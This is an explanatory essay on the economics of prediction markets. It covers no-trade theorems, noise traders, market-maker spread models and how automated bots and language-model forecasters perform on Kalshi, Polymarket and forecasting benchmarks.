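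*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) uses "trade" to mean players constantly changing their strategies. Nobody in its model buys or sells anything, so its apparently opposite conclusion about identical agents gives no reason to expect copies of a forecaster to exchange contracts. The paper studies games such as matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player commits to a repeating sequence of moves. If the sequences have the same length, a player who is not winning every round could always do better by choosing a sequence that beats the opponent's move for move, so the players never settle.

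Forecasters with different models and different data are a harder case. Different data alone would not make them trade, because the theorem already allows for it, but interpreting information differently can. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), two traders want to bet on their disagreement rather than insure against a risk. Each starts with 5 units of a good in all three possible states of the world. After they interpret the same public information differently, both prefer a swap that gives one of them 5.30 units in the second state and 4.81 in the others.

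Forecasters don't need identical priors to reach agreement, though. According to *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), researchers have proved agreement theorems that replace perfect reasoning with calibration conditions. In its simplest form, calibration means that events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) looks for procedures that predictors with limited computing power could carry out. But in these procedures the predictors share their estimates and revise them, which competing traders have no duty to do. Traders' orders also reveal much less than shared estimates would.

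Condition 1 fails when owners want to hedge. A restaurant that loses business whenever it snows may pay 22 cents for YES on snow even if its software and a rival program both put the chance at 20%. Automating the restaurant's trades would not remove its reason to hedge.

The fourth condition fails if a program cannot be sure that the other side is rational. Suppose Alice believes that one trader in ten would accept her bid whatever their forecast. If someone accepts, her estimate falls from 60% to 51.9%, so she still expects to gain 1.9 cents a contract. If Bob makes the same assumption about people who post bids, he also expects to gain 1.9 cents, or about 0.1 cents after the taker's fee. They can then trade, although they can't both be right about the profit. If they believe that only one trader in twenty ignores their forecast, the expected gain is 1 cent, which is less than the fee, so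 Bob won't accept.

Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, proved that even a slight suspicion that one trader is irrational can make a trade acceptable to both sides. Morris (2009), in the lecture *Trade and Information*, explains that slight doubts may still not matter much, because the no-trade result holds approximately if everyone is nearly certain that the conditions hold, nearly certain that everyone else is nearly certain, and so on.

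Machines may also fail to follow the reasoning far enough. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports experiments in which AI agents trading with an automated market maker struggled when the problem required more than two levels of reasoning about what others knew.

A trader can learn to stop trading without any of this reasoning. Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Learning and Belief Based Trade*, modelled risk-averse traders who meet repeatedly, learn from their own results and know how they would have done without trading. Unless traders have another motive, such as hedging or enjoyment, trade based on different beliefs dies out in the long run, because at least one trader would be better off not trading. Traders on a prediction market can easily compare their results with not trading, since someone who stays out gains and loses nothing.

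However, their model assumes a fixed group of traders and fixed underlying probabilities. New programs may keep arriving, and their owners may need to trade to find out how good the programs are. Lubensky and Smith (2014) show in *Learning from Speculating and the No Trade Theorem* that this motive can produce trade even among fully rational people with a common prior. Traders who discover that they have little skill leave, so this source of money lasts only as long as new entrants are willing to lose money to find out how skilled they are.

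### Differing priors, overconfidence and price formation

The most common objection to these results is that people do not share a prior. The economist John Harsanyi held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree. But he did not regard this as conclusive, because each may suspect the other of a systematic bias in handling the evidence.

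*No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) states that risk-neutral traders have no mutually acceptable trade if and only if their beliefs are consistent with a common prior. Gizatulina and Hellman dispute the usual lesson that differing priors lead to speculation, arguing that they cannot do so while rationality is common knowledge. But they also find that a little doubt about the other side's rationality is enough to bring trade back, so the dispute may make little difference on an anonymous exchange.

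Inside information can stop trade even when traders have different priors. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) considers traders who all know that one of them may be able to verify an asset's value. For an event contract, it is enough for it to be common knowledge that if the answer were going to be YES, some trader would know this for certain. Disagreement then cannot be common knowledge, and nobody else should accept that trader's offers. Yet many people bought YES on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, a question his family could have answered. At least some of those buyers probably either did not reason this way or had another motive.

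Trade driven by differing priors may also do little to make prices more accurate. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds that such trade follows the direction of the disagreement, not of private information. Two programs with different training could therefore trade heavily without revealing much of their private information.

Overconfidence is one kind of disagreement. In Morris's lecture, Alice receives a signal about which of two equally likely events will happen. She thinks the signal is right three-quarters of the time, but Bob thinks it is right only two-thirds of the time. Bob will pay her $24 if the signal is right, and she will pay him $60 if it is wrong. Both want the bet because she expects to gain $3 on average (¾ × 24 − ¼ × 60) and he expects to gain $4 (⅓ × 60 − ⅔ × 24).

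Underconfidence does not work the same way. Suppose Alice trusts her signal less than Bob does, and they reverse the payments, so she pays $24 when she is right and receives $60 when she is wrong. She could then collect more by deliberately predicting wrongly, so Bob has no reason to accept. A market of automated forecasters would therefore get more trade from programs that overrate their data than from programs that underrate it. The overconfident programs would also lose money, which their owners could see in their accounts.

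In *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument*, the economist David Glasner (2021) argues that the theorem is better read as a proof that its assumptions are absurd, because it implies that no one ever profits from private information. The theorem relies on rational expectations, which Glasner takes to mean that every trader can already calculate the correct price, leaving no need to explain how trading produces it. Part of Milgrom and Stokey's answer is that traders can learn from price changes, but Glasner points out that a price can change for more than one reason.

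For example, a trader who relied only on the jump in the price of YES in Kalshi's Netflix contract would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Glasner's point is a strong objection to the idea that traders can recover everyone's information from prices, but a weaker one to Alice and Bob's reasoning. Alice and Bob only have to ask why someone would accept a particular offer, which makers on real exchanges have to ask all the time.

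### If only forecasters were left

The theorem implies that forecasters who interpret the evidence the same way, and know this about each other, could not expect to profit from one another's trades. After fees, they would lose money as a group. The theorem does not imply that trading would stop if casual bettors left, because hedgers, overconfident programs and newcomers testing their skill could all keep a market open.

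Milgrom and Stokey also proved that prices can adjust to reflect all the traders' private evidence even though nobody trades, so a lack of trading doesn't imply that prices are wrong. On an order book, this is easiest to see with public news. If the official forecast changes to heavy snow, makers can cancel their old offers to sell YES and post higher ones before anyone buys a contract.

Other traders can't respond to private evidence until its owner acts. The proof also assumes that traders already have their evidence, whereas real forecasters have to pay for data, computing and research. Milgrom and Stokey themselves called it a disturbing question why anyone would gather information without being able to profit from it. Losing casual bettors would therefore do the most harm to contracts that depend on expensive private research, and the least to those that mostly follow free public information.

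## Noise traders and how their losses pay for information

Milgrom and Stokey asked why anyone would gather information. The standard answer in finance is that some people trade for reasons other than information, and their losses pay for it. In *Futures Markets and Public Policy*, Black and Stone (1982) argued that only a large number of these "noise traders" could explain how much people trade on securities and futures markets. They said some traders can afford to buy information because they recover the cost from noise traders. Even so, they expected markets to work better if someone found a way to restrict noise traders.

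### Who counts as a noise trader

In *Noise*, Black (1986) describes noise traders as people who treat noise as if it were information, or who simply like to trade. The first group can include careful people. Suppose the official forecast changes to heavy snow and YES rises to 60 cents. Someone who reads the forecast an hour later and buys at 60 has a sensible reason based on a true fact, but the price already reflects that fact. Black thought even skilled traders could never be sure they were avoiding this mistake.

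Economists often use "noise trader" more broadly, for anyone whose orders aren't based on better information. Four kinds matter on a prediction market, and they differ in how much they will overpay and what would make them stop trading.

Gamblers pay for excitement, and may accept losing a few dollars on average for an evening of it. Partisans back the team or candidate they want to win. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money”* describes sports fans who bet on the home team without looking at the odds, presumably because they trust better-informed bettors to have kept the odds fair. Biased bettors expect to profit but misjudge the chances, like the Kalshi takers who overpay for YES. Hedgers want protection, so the restaurant that pays 22 cents for a snow contract worth 20 is not making a mistake.

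An honest probability would put off a biased bettor who believed it, but not a hedger, and perhaps not a gambler.

Black expected it to be hard to show that noise traders lose money, because nobody sees a stock's true value. This is easier to check with event contracts, because each one settles at a known value.

### Savers, gamblers and sharps

In a 2024 essay for Works in Progress, Nick Whitaker and Zachary Mazlish sort traders by purpose. Savers want to build wealth, gamblers want thrills, and sharps want to profit from better analysis. On the stock market, much of the sharps' profit comes from savers. Someone who puts part of every pay cheque into a retirement account will accept a slightly worse price than the fair one, and sharps compete to take the other side of that trade. Prediction markets offer savers nothing, so sharps there have to make their money from gamblers and the occasional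 hedger.

The essay doubted that there would be enough gamblers or hedgers. Gamblers like quick results. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on one match already in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. Even for the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of the trading volume came in the last week. A company that wants to hedge against a new law mostly fears the law's effect on markets, and it can already insure against a fall in share prices.

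Whitaker and Mazlish therefore expected little growth, even if every legal barrier disappeared. Only ten Kalshi contracts had more than $100,000 of trading at the time. Their forecast now looks wrong, since Akey and colleagues later studied $67 billion of Polymarket trades. The explanation behind the forecast has held up better, because the sports contracts Kalshi has added offer the quick results and community of fans that Whitaker and Mazlish said gamblers look for.

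### What informed traders cost everyone else

Noise traders' money usually reaches informed traders through market makers, who lose to informed traders and have to recover the loss from everyone else. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed how this produces a bid-ask spread even if market makers have no costs and earn no profit.

In a simple model, traders arrive one at a time to trade a contract on an event with a 50% chance. A share *m* of them know the outcome, but market makers cannot tell which ones. The rest are noise traders, who are equally likely to buy YES or sell it (that is, buy NO), whatever the price. Competition drives market makers' average profit to zero.

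Suppose 10 traders in every 100 know the outcome. If the event is going to happen, all 10 buy YES, along with 45 of the 90 noise traders. If it is not, only 45 noise traders buy. Of the 100 purchases across both cases, 55 come when the event is going to happen, so a maker who sells YES for less than 55 cents will lose money on average. By the same reasoning, a maker can pay at most 45 cents for YES without losing money on average.

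In general, a maker who sells at price A breaks even when losses to informed buyers equal gains from noise traders:

m × (1 − A) = (1 − m) × (A − ½)

This gives an asking price of (1 + m)/2. The matching bid is (1 − m)/2, so the spread in dollars equals the informed share. If the 10 informed traders stay while noise traders leave, the cost to those who remain goes up:

| Noise traders | Informed share | Price to buy YES | Price to sell YES | Average loss per noise trader | Total loss |
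|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 55 cents | 45 cents | 5 cents | $4.50 |
| 40 | 20% | 60 cents | 40 cents | 10 cents | $4.00 |
| 10 | 50% | 75 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents | $2.50 |
| 0 | 100% | $1 | 0 | none | 0 |

Noise traders' total losses fall slowly at first as they leave the market. When 50 of the 90 leave, each of the remaining 40 loses twice as much, so informed traders collect only 11% less. Once only informed traders remain, YES costs a dollar to buy and sells for nothing, so nobody can gain from trading and trade stops.

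Real noise traders would leave if their losses grew too large, and each departure can cause others by raising the average loss for those who remain. Suppose 30 of the 90 move to a new casino app. The average loss for the remaining 60 rises from 5 cents to about 7.1. If 20 of them won't accept a loss above 7 cents, they leave too, and the loss rises to 10 cents. That drives out another 25, who won't accept more than 9 cents. The last 15 now face a loss of 20 cents each. If none of them will pay more than 15, the market closes, even though all 90 were willing to trade at the original prices.

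Glosten and Milgrom also considered noise traders who respond to prices. In one version, the most that a noise trader will pay for YES on a 50–50 event is equally likely to be any amount from zero to a dollar. The asking price is then 55.6 cents if 10% of traders know the outcome and 66.7 cents if 25% do. At 50%, it reaches a dollar and trade stops.

A market that closes this way tends to stay closed, because there are no trades to reveal some of what the informed traders know and narrow the gap between them and everyone else. Makers have to wait for the news to come out elsewhere. Glosten and Milgrom suggested letting a dealer profit on some trades to cover losses on others, while limiting the spread. Kalshi's market-maker programme is somewhat similar.

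Automated forecasters would usually be less dangerous to makers than these insiders, because they do not know the outcome. If informed traders make up 10% of traders and know only whether the chance of YES is 60% or 40%, makers can sell YES at 51 cents and buy it at 49. If better software lets the same traders tell a 90% chance from a 10% chance, those prices become 54 and 46. Noise traders then lose four times as much per trade, even though the share of informed traders has not changed.

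Noise trading also slows the price's move toward the correct value. In Glosten and Milgrom's model with fully informed insiders, when 10% of traders are informed, the price of a 50–50 contract takes about 147 trades on average to reach 95 cents if the event will happen, or 5 cents if it won't. When 20% are informed, it takes about 36. So if half the noise traders left and the market stayed open, each remaining trade would do more to correct the price. Noise traders would also lose roughly half as much in total before the price reached that point, because the spread would be twice as wide but last for only a quarter as many trades.

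### When bookmakers stop taking bets

A bookmaker faces the same problem as a market maker, and research on betting gives some idea of how few informed bettors it takes to close a market. Shin (1991), in *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders*, studied a bookmaker some of whose customers have better information. The bookmaker's most profitable prices are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. If the favourite has an 80% chance and the outsider 20%, the favourite is four times as likely to win but a bet on it costs only twice as much. This relative overpricing of outsiders is called the favourite–longshot bias.

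*How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (Whelan, 2023) shows that in Shin's model, this bias comes from disagreement among the bettors who are not insiders. Insiders make both bets worse value, but they don't cause the bias, because their share cancels out of the ratio between the two prices. Other economists often cite the model as evidence that insiders do cause it.

Shin had assumed that ordinary bettors' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, whatever the true chance. Whelan instead assumed that the estimates are right on average and never off by more than six percentage points, and set the bookmaker's running costs at 2% of stakes. If insiders place 2.5% of the bets, the bookmaker can make money only on matches where the favorite has more than a 67% chance of winning. At 5%, the favorite needs more than an 85% chance. If insiders place more than 5% of the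 bets, the bookmaker would lose money on every match and does best by taking no bets.

The market is this fragile because people who roughly know the odds will not accept much worse ones, so the bookmaker earns too little from them to cover the insiders' winnings. Under Shin's assumption, the bookmaker still makes good profits when insiders place 10% of the bets. But under the same assumption, ordinary bettors who back a team with a 15% chance of winning would lose 62% of their stakes even without insiders. In Whelan's records, the tenth of bets with the longest odds lost only 17% across 84,230 football matches and 23% across 58,112 tennis matches.

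Whelan points out that the insiders in this model need not know every result, because a larger group with partial knowledge has the same effect. If a quarter of the money belonged to people who knew the winner one time in ten and otherwise bet like everybody else, the bookmaker would face the same problem as if 2.5% of the money belonged to people who always knew the winner. Partial knowledge is a better description of a good forecaster's position, although no forecaster is certain of some results and has no advantage on the rest.

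Whelan's percentages do not apply directly to Kalshi. The model has a single bookmaker, whereas on an exchange other makers can keep quoting when one withdraws. Kalshi's takers are also wrong on average about YES, which gives makers an income that Whelan's bookmaker does not have. The calculations still suggest that the number of casual bettors is a poor measure of funding, because a small crowd with bad estimates can support more informed trading than a large crowd with good ones.

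### How much a forecast can earn

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, informed traders arrive at random and buy one contract at a time. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) asked how much the only trader who knows an asset's value should buy, and how much that trader could earn.

The insider and the noise traders submit their orders at the same time. Makers see only the total and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value. If buy orders exceed sell orders by 500 contracts, the insider may be buying, or more casual traders than usual may have happened to pick YES. The insider can profit because makers can't tell which. A larger order earns more contracts but also pushes the price further against the insider, who does best by buying enough to move the price, on average, halfway to the true value.

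The result is a short formula:

insider's average profit = ½ × uncertainty × noise

Both quantities are standard deviations. Uncertainty measures how far the final value tends to be from the opening price, and noise measures how far noise traders' purchases tend to differ from their sales. Kyle's insider knows the final value, but the formula also works for a forecaster if uncertainty instead measures how far the forecast tends to be from the opening price.

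Suppose uncertainty is 20 cents and noise is 1,000 contracts. A forecaster who thinks YES is 20 cents too cheap buys 1,000 contracts. This raises the price by 10 cents on average, leaving a profit of 10 cents per contract, or $100. If noise is only 100 contracts, the same forecaster buys 100, the price still rises by 10 cents, and the profit is $10. The average profits over all forecasts are also $100 and $10.

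After one round of trading, the price reflects half of the insider's information, measured by variance, however much noise trading there is. The insider trades more when there is more noise, which offsets the noise's effect on how much the price reveals. Over many rounds, the insider trades gradually, and the price reflects all of the information by the end.

But that assumes somebody already has the information. If noise trading fell from 1,000 contracts to 100, the profit from the information would fall from $100 to $10. Research that costs $40 would no longer be worth doing, and the price wouldn't reflect what it would have found. An automated forecast that costs $5 would still be profitable. The research needs at least 400 contracts of noise trading to cover its cost, while the automated forecast needs only 50.

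When noise traders act independently, noise falls more slowly than their number. If 10,000 people each buy or sell 10 contracts at random, most of their orders cancel out and the typical imbalance is 1,000 contracts. For the imbalance to fall to 100, all but 100 of those people would have to leave, and the loss per person would rise from 1 cent to 10 cents. If noise traders tend to buy or sell together, as fans of one team might, the imbalance shrinks much faster as they leave.

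Kyle's single insider also faces no competition. Extending the calculation to N forecasters who all have the same estimate, each earns

uncertainty × noise ÷ (√N × (N + 1))

and the price reflects N/(N + 1) of their information. If forecasters keep entering as long as each can cover the cost, and uncertainty is still 20 cents, the results are:

| Noise | Cost of a forecast | Forecasters who enter | Share of their information in the price |
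|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 contracts | $40 | 2 | 67% |
| 1,000 contracts | $5 | 11 | 92% |
| 125 contracts | $5 | 2 | 67% |
| 100 contracts | $5 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 contracts | $40 | 0 | 0% |

If a forecast costs an eighth as much, prices stay equally accurate with an eighth of the noise trading. This is the main reply to premise 5, which holds that prices get worse once casual traders stop losing money. Prices become more accurate if the cost falls faster than noise trading, even as casual traders leave, and less accurate if noise trading falls faster. In the fourth row, the cost falls eightfold but noise trading falls tenfold, so prices become slightly less accurate.

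### Does less noise make prices worse?

Kyle's result raises the possibility that noise might not affect accuracy at all, which would be a problem for the argument about funding. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) reached a similar conclusion in a model where traders decide whether to pay for research.

In their model, anyone can pay a cost *c* to learn something about what an asset will be worth. Everyone else tries to work it out from the price. Random changes in the supply of the asset also move the price, so the price reveals only part of what the researchers know. Traders keep buying research until those who pay for it are no better off than those who do not. At that point:

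share of the research that the price reveals = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* measures the quality of the research as the variance it can explain divided by the variance it cannot. If *n* is 1 and *a* × *c* is 0.1, the price reveals 78% of the research. This rises to 89% if the cost *c* halves, and to 98% at a tenth of the original cost.

The formula does not include the amount of noise. If noise falls by half, the price is at first more informative, so some traders stop paying for research and rely on the price instead. This continues until half as many traders pay for research, at which point the price is exactly as informative as before. Grossman and Stiglitz proved this only for cases in which some traders buy the research and others do not.

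Without noise, the model has no equilibrium. If anyone pays for research, the price reveals all of it, so nobody has a reason to pay. But if nobody pays, the first person to do so would profit, provided the research is cheap enough, so neither situation can last. The "impossibility" in the title is that prices cannot reflect all information if information costs money.

Black disagreed, predicting in *Noise* that more noise trading will attract more research but still leave prices less accurate, because informed traders take risks when they bet against the crowd and can't be sure they are right. Kyle similarly notes that extra noise would destabilise prices if the insider disliked risk. On Black's view, a prediction market's prices would improve if some casual traders left. His argument is probably stronger for stocks, which can stay mispriced for years, than for contracts that settle within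 days.

None of these theories implies that prices steadily get worse as noise traders leave. Premise 5 also needs a cost that does not shrink with the market. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the number of researchers can fall smoothly towards zero because there are always many small traders. But a contract on a local election may interest only one researcher, or none. Once the available profit falls below what that researcher has to spend, accuracy drops suddenly.

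### Which forecasts get cheaper

How well cheap forecasts can preserve a market's accuracy therefore depends on what a forecast costs to make. A program that reads public documents can replace hours of human reading for a few dollars. But if the forecast rests on a private poll that costs $10,000, better software does not eliminate that cost. With uncertainty of 20 cents, Kyle's formula implies that noise trading must reach 100,000 contracts for an informed trader's profits to cover the poll. Such a market still needs casual traders' money, unless somebody pays for the poll for another reason.

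Some contracts need almost no research funding of their own. According to Works in Progress, the three most popular Kalshi contracts in May 2024 were about the Federal Reserve's interest rates, which futures traders were already pricing in a much larger market. A market maker on Kalshi can start from the futures price for free. Grossman and Stiglitz imagined a similar duplication, in which a market adds a security that pays 1 if an asset does better than expected and nothing otherwise. This is effectively an event contract. The two prices together could reveal everything the researchers knew, and nobody would then have a reason to do the research. In practice, the futures market has its own hedgers to fund research, so losing Kalshi's casual traders would probably do little harm to these prices.

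Trading costs also set a minimum on the funding that forecasters need. The forecaster who earned $10 when noise was 100 contracts would owe about $1.75 in Kalshi's general taker fees for buying 100 contracts at around 50 cents. After subtracting that fee and the $5 cost of the forecast, the profit would be about $3.25. Cutting the forecast's cost from $5 to 5 cents would not reduce the fee.

The exchange needs that fee to write the rules for each contract, check the result and pay its staff. Grossman and Stiglitz proved that trade nearly stops when information becomes very cheap, because everyone buys it and ends up with the same beliefs. Gamblers would keep trading anyway, but if they left too, an exchange could have accurate prices and hardly any trades. It would still have its fixed costs, and Grossman and Stiglitz expected markets with such costs to close before the noise disappeared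 completely.

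## What automated traders are better at

Bloomberg found that most of the profits on Polymarket go to accounts that look automated. Only one of the three kinds of program called "bots" makes its money by forecasting, so this finding may support premise 3, that automated forecasters will take most of the winning side, less than it seems to.

### Arbitrage, market making and forecasting

An arbitrage program looks for prices that contradict each other. Suppose three candidates are running and exactly one will win. A trader who buys NO on all three is sure to collect $2, because two of them will lose. If the three contracts cost 60, 65 and 70 cents, the set costs $1.95 and the program makes 5 cents whoever wins.

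Some programs profit when a prediction market is slow to update its odds. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes one that traded 15-minute contracts on Bitcoin and two other cryptocurrencies. Polymarket's odds sometimes lagged when prices moved on large crypto exchanges. If a jump in Bitcoin makes YES worth 70 cents and a trader's earlier offer to sell it for 60 cents is still open, the first buyer to accept it expects to gain 10 cents at the seller's expense.

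A market-making program posts offers to buy both YES and NO, perhaps at 48 cents each. If other traders accept both offers, the program has paid 96 cents for a pair that is sure to pay $1. If they accept only one, it is left holding a bet, so it needs to cancel offers quickly when news arrives. Software can do this on many contracts at once.

An automated forecaster trades when the price is far enough from its own estimate. If it estimates a 70% chance of snow and a YES contract costs 60 cents, it expects to gain 10 cents, or 8.3 after Kalshi's general taker fee. If the true chance is 60%, as the price implies, the forecaster loses the fee on average.

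### How much arbitrage pays

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimated that traders earned $39.6 million from arbitrage on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. About $29 million came from sets of related contracts, like those on the three candidates above, and $10.6 million from buying or selling both YES and NO on a single contract. Trades across logically linked markets, such as those on who would win the US presidency and by how much, earned only about $95,000. The most successful account made $2 million from 4,049 trades.

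*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) applied stricter rules to the same period and found $291,424 in arbitrage profit, less than 1% of what Saguillo and colleagues had found. Saguillo and colleagues had treated an account's purchases as a single arbitrage if they fell within about an hour of each other. Someone who buys YES at 48 cents and NO at 49 cents half an hour later makes 3 cents, but the price could have moved against them in the meantime.

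Gebele and colleagues counted complete sets of contracts that a trader assembled within ten minutes. They also counted sets of NO contracts that a trader bought and, within about ten seconds, exchanged through a Polymarket function that releases cash before the event is decided. They left out trades in YES and NO on the same contract, because both sides share one order book and the exchange would immediately match any two offers that together cost less than $1. They found only 20 mismatches between the two sides in 308 million messages from a week in May 2026, which they attribute to errors in the data feed.

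The smaller figure is the better estimate of riskless profit. Traders may have earned the rest of the $39.6 million, but they probably took risks to do so, many of them as makers.

Competition has also made arbitrage less profitable. Gebele and colleagues found that the median profit from exchanging a set of NO contracts was about $1 until July 2024, 20 cents from then until the end of 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. Polymarket has no exchange function for sets of YES contracts, so a trader who buys a mispriced set has to wait for the event before getting any money back. Mispriced YES sets were far more common, and many stayed mispriced for over 50 minutes.

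Gebele and colleagues found $1.1 million of arbitrage profit across all the periods they studied. Polymarket's bots have made more than a hundred times that, so most of their money must come from sources other than arbitrage.

### Correct picks and good prices

Joshua Della Vedova, a professor at the University of San Diego's business school, looked for the source of those profits in 222 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and February 2026. He sorted wallets by how they traded, as LeCompte, in *Prediction Versus Execution*, reports:

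| Group | Rule | Wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | More than 50 trades a day, or more than 1,000 in all | 73,935 |
| Sophisticated | Over $10,000 traded, in varied markets, on more than 30 days | 64,913 |
| Active retail | 10 to 1,000 trades | 1,305,716 |
| Casual | 2 to 9 trades | 421,983 |
| One-shot | 1 trade | 114,861 |

Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reports how much of each trader group's returns came from picking the right side and how much came from getting a good price. Bots made $133 million even though they picked the right side 49.9% of the time, less often than retail traders, who lost money while picking it 51.3% of the time.

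This is possible because a correct pick is worth less if it costs more. Suppose one trader buys 100 different contracts at 50 cents each, and another buys 100 at 85 cents:

| | Bought at 50 cents | Bought at 85 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 | $85 |
| Contracts that pay $1 | 55 | 80 |
| Profit | +$5 | −$5 |

The second trader loses money despite being right far more often, because average profit per contract, before fees, is the share of contracts that win minus the average price paid.

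On average, bots entered their positions more than eight days before a contract settled, and casual traders about three days before. Quantpedia reports that this timing explains roughly 70% of the bots' advantage. The rest comes from earning the spread instead of paying it and from placing orders better.

But early buyers profit only if early prices are wrong and they buy the underpriced side. If prices were always accurate, contracts bought at 50 cents would win half the time, those bought at 85 cents would win 85% of the time, and both buyers would break even. Early buyers could do this by forecasting well, or by posting offers on both sides and letting impatient takers overpay, as makers on Kalshi do.

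Della Vedova's results favour the second explanation, because no group picked winners more often than prices implied. But the split between picking winners and getting good prices depends on what counts as a fair price. When he used the average price weighted by trade size, a common benchmark, skill at getting good prices looked only a fifth as persistent. The pattern may also hold only for simple yes-or-no bets. In 14.1 million stock option contracts, where traders also choose a strike price and an expiry date, the more accurate traders did earn more.

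Automation by itself is not much of an advantage, because most bots lose money. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, by Silverman, Popper and Patino for Bloomberg, applied Della Vedova's definition of a bot to Polymarket accounts active since the start of 2025. Like him, they found that most bots lost money, but the winners gained so much that bots as a group came out ahead.

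Sorting by number of trades also puts some accounts in the wrong group. An enthusiast who makes 1,001 trades by hand over three years counts as a bot, while a program that processes the news and trades twice a day for a year counts as a retail trader. A trader who splits one strategy between two wallets may appear as one winning bot and one losing bot. The rule identifies market-making programs fairly well because they trade constantly, but it is a poor way to find automated forecasters, and some of their results may be counted among the retail traders'.

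### Language models with money at stake

The clearest public evidence on how automated forecasters perform comes from *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own recent results, could search the web and make notes, and decided whether to trade. It could put no more than 15% of its account into any one market. From 9 February, the models also traded with real money on Polymarket.

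| Model | Kalshi return (trades) | Polymarket return (trades) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% (361) | −0.1% (95) |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | −20.0% (424) | −1.9% (18) |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% (452) | −0.4% (127) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% (886) | −2.7% (86) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% (664) | −1.8% (155) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% (129) | 0% (0) |

Over the four weeks when the models could trade on both exchanges, they lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. The researchers limited them to 29 series of contracts on Kalshi but let them search all of Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the models chose better markets on Polymarket or found better prices there. The models also traded less on Polymarket, and one never traded at all, which would reduce losses regardless of skill.

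The win rates illustrate Della Vedova's point. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets but lost money, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% and nearly broke even.

The experiment tested the models only as takers, because their orders had to execute immediately. Zhang and colleagues report that spreads are often 2 to 5 cents. At a price of about 50 cents, half the spread plus Kalshi's general taker fee totals 2.75 to 4.25 cents, or about 5% to 9% of the stake. A model whose forecasts were no better than the market's would lose between a fifth and a third of its money after staking its whole account four times. The Kalshi losses could therefore come from trading too much rather than forecasting badly. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) offers a way to test this by replaying historical order books to trading agents, with fees and separate rules for makers and takers.

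Zhang and colleagues also let four newer models trade with simulated money for three days. Results on Polymarket ranged from a gain of 6.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to a loss of 10.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three days is too short to tell skill from luck, and real orders, unlike simulated ones, don't always find a buyer or seller.

Specialised systems have done far better. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports that the startup Preseen turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Its money must have doubled about every two weeks on average, so it was probably betting on contracts that settled quickly. This shows that an AI system can win a great deal on a real exchange, but not how often such systems win, since founders whose programs lost money have less reason to publicise it.

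### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide more systematic evidence because they score every entrant. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. In late 2025, the best language models were still about a year's progress behind superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that they would catch up in November 2026.

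The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. Cassi's system, which ranked highest, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final estimate. The comparison is weaker because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

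Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts without trading, compares people and bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. The bots had been 20.03 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 behind in spring 2026. People still had the four highest individual scores. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, so only the best bots have caught up.

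In another Metaculus contest, the 2026 Summer Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August, including first. De Neufville, a skilled human forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote a year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now considers them close. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems.

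### AI against the market price

A forecaster can match the world's best experts and still make no money, because traders profit only by beating the price. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from other forecasting platforms, and forecasters see the platform's price or crowd estimate when they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how a forecaster who simply repeated that number would score. On the benchmark's index, higher is better:

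| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

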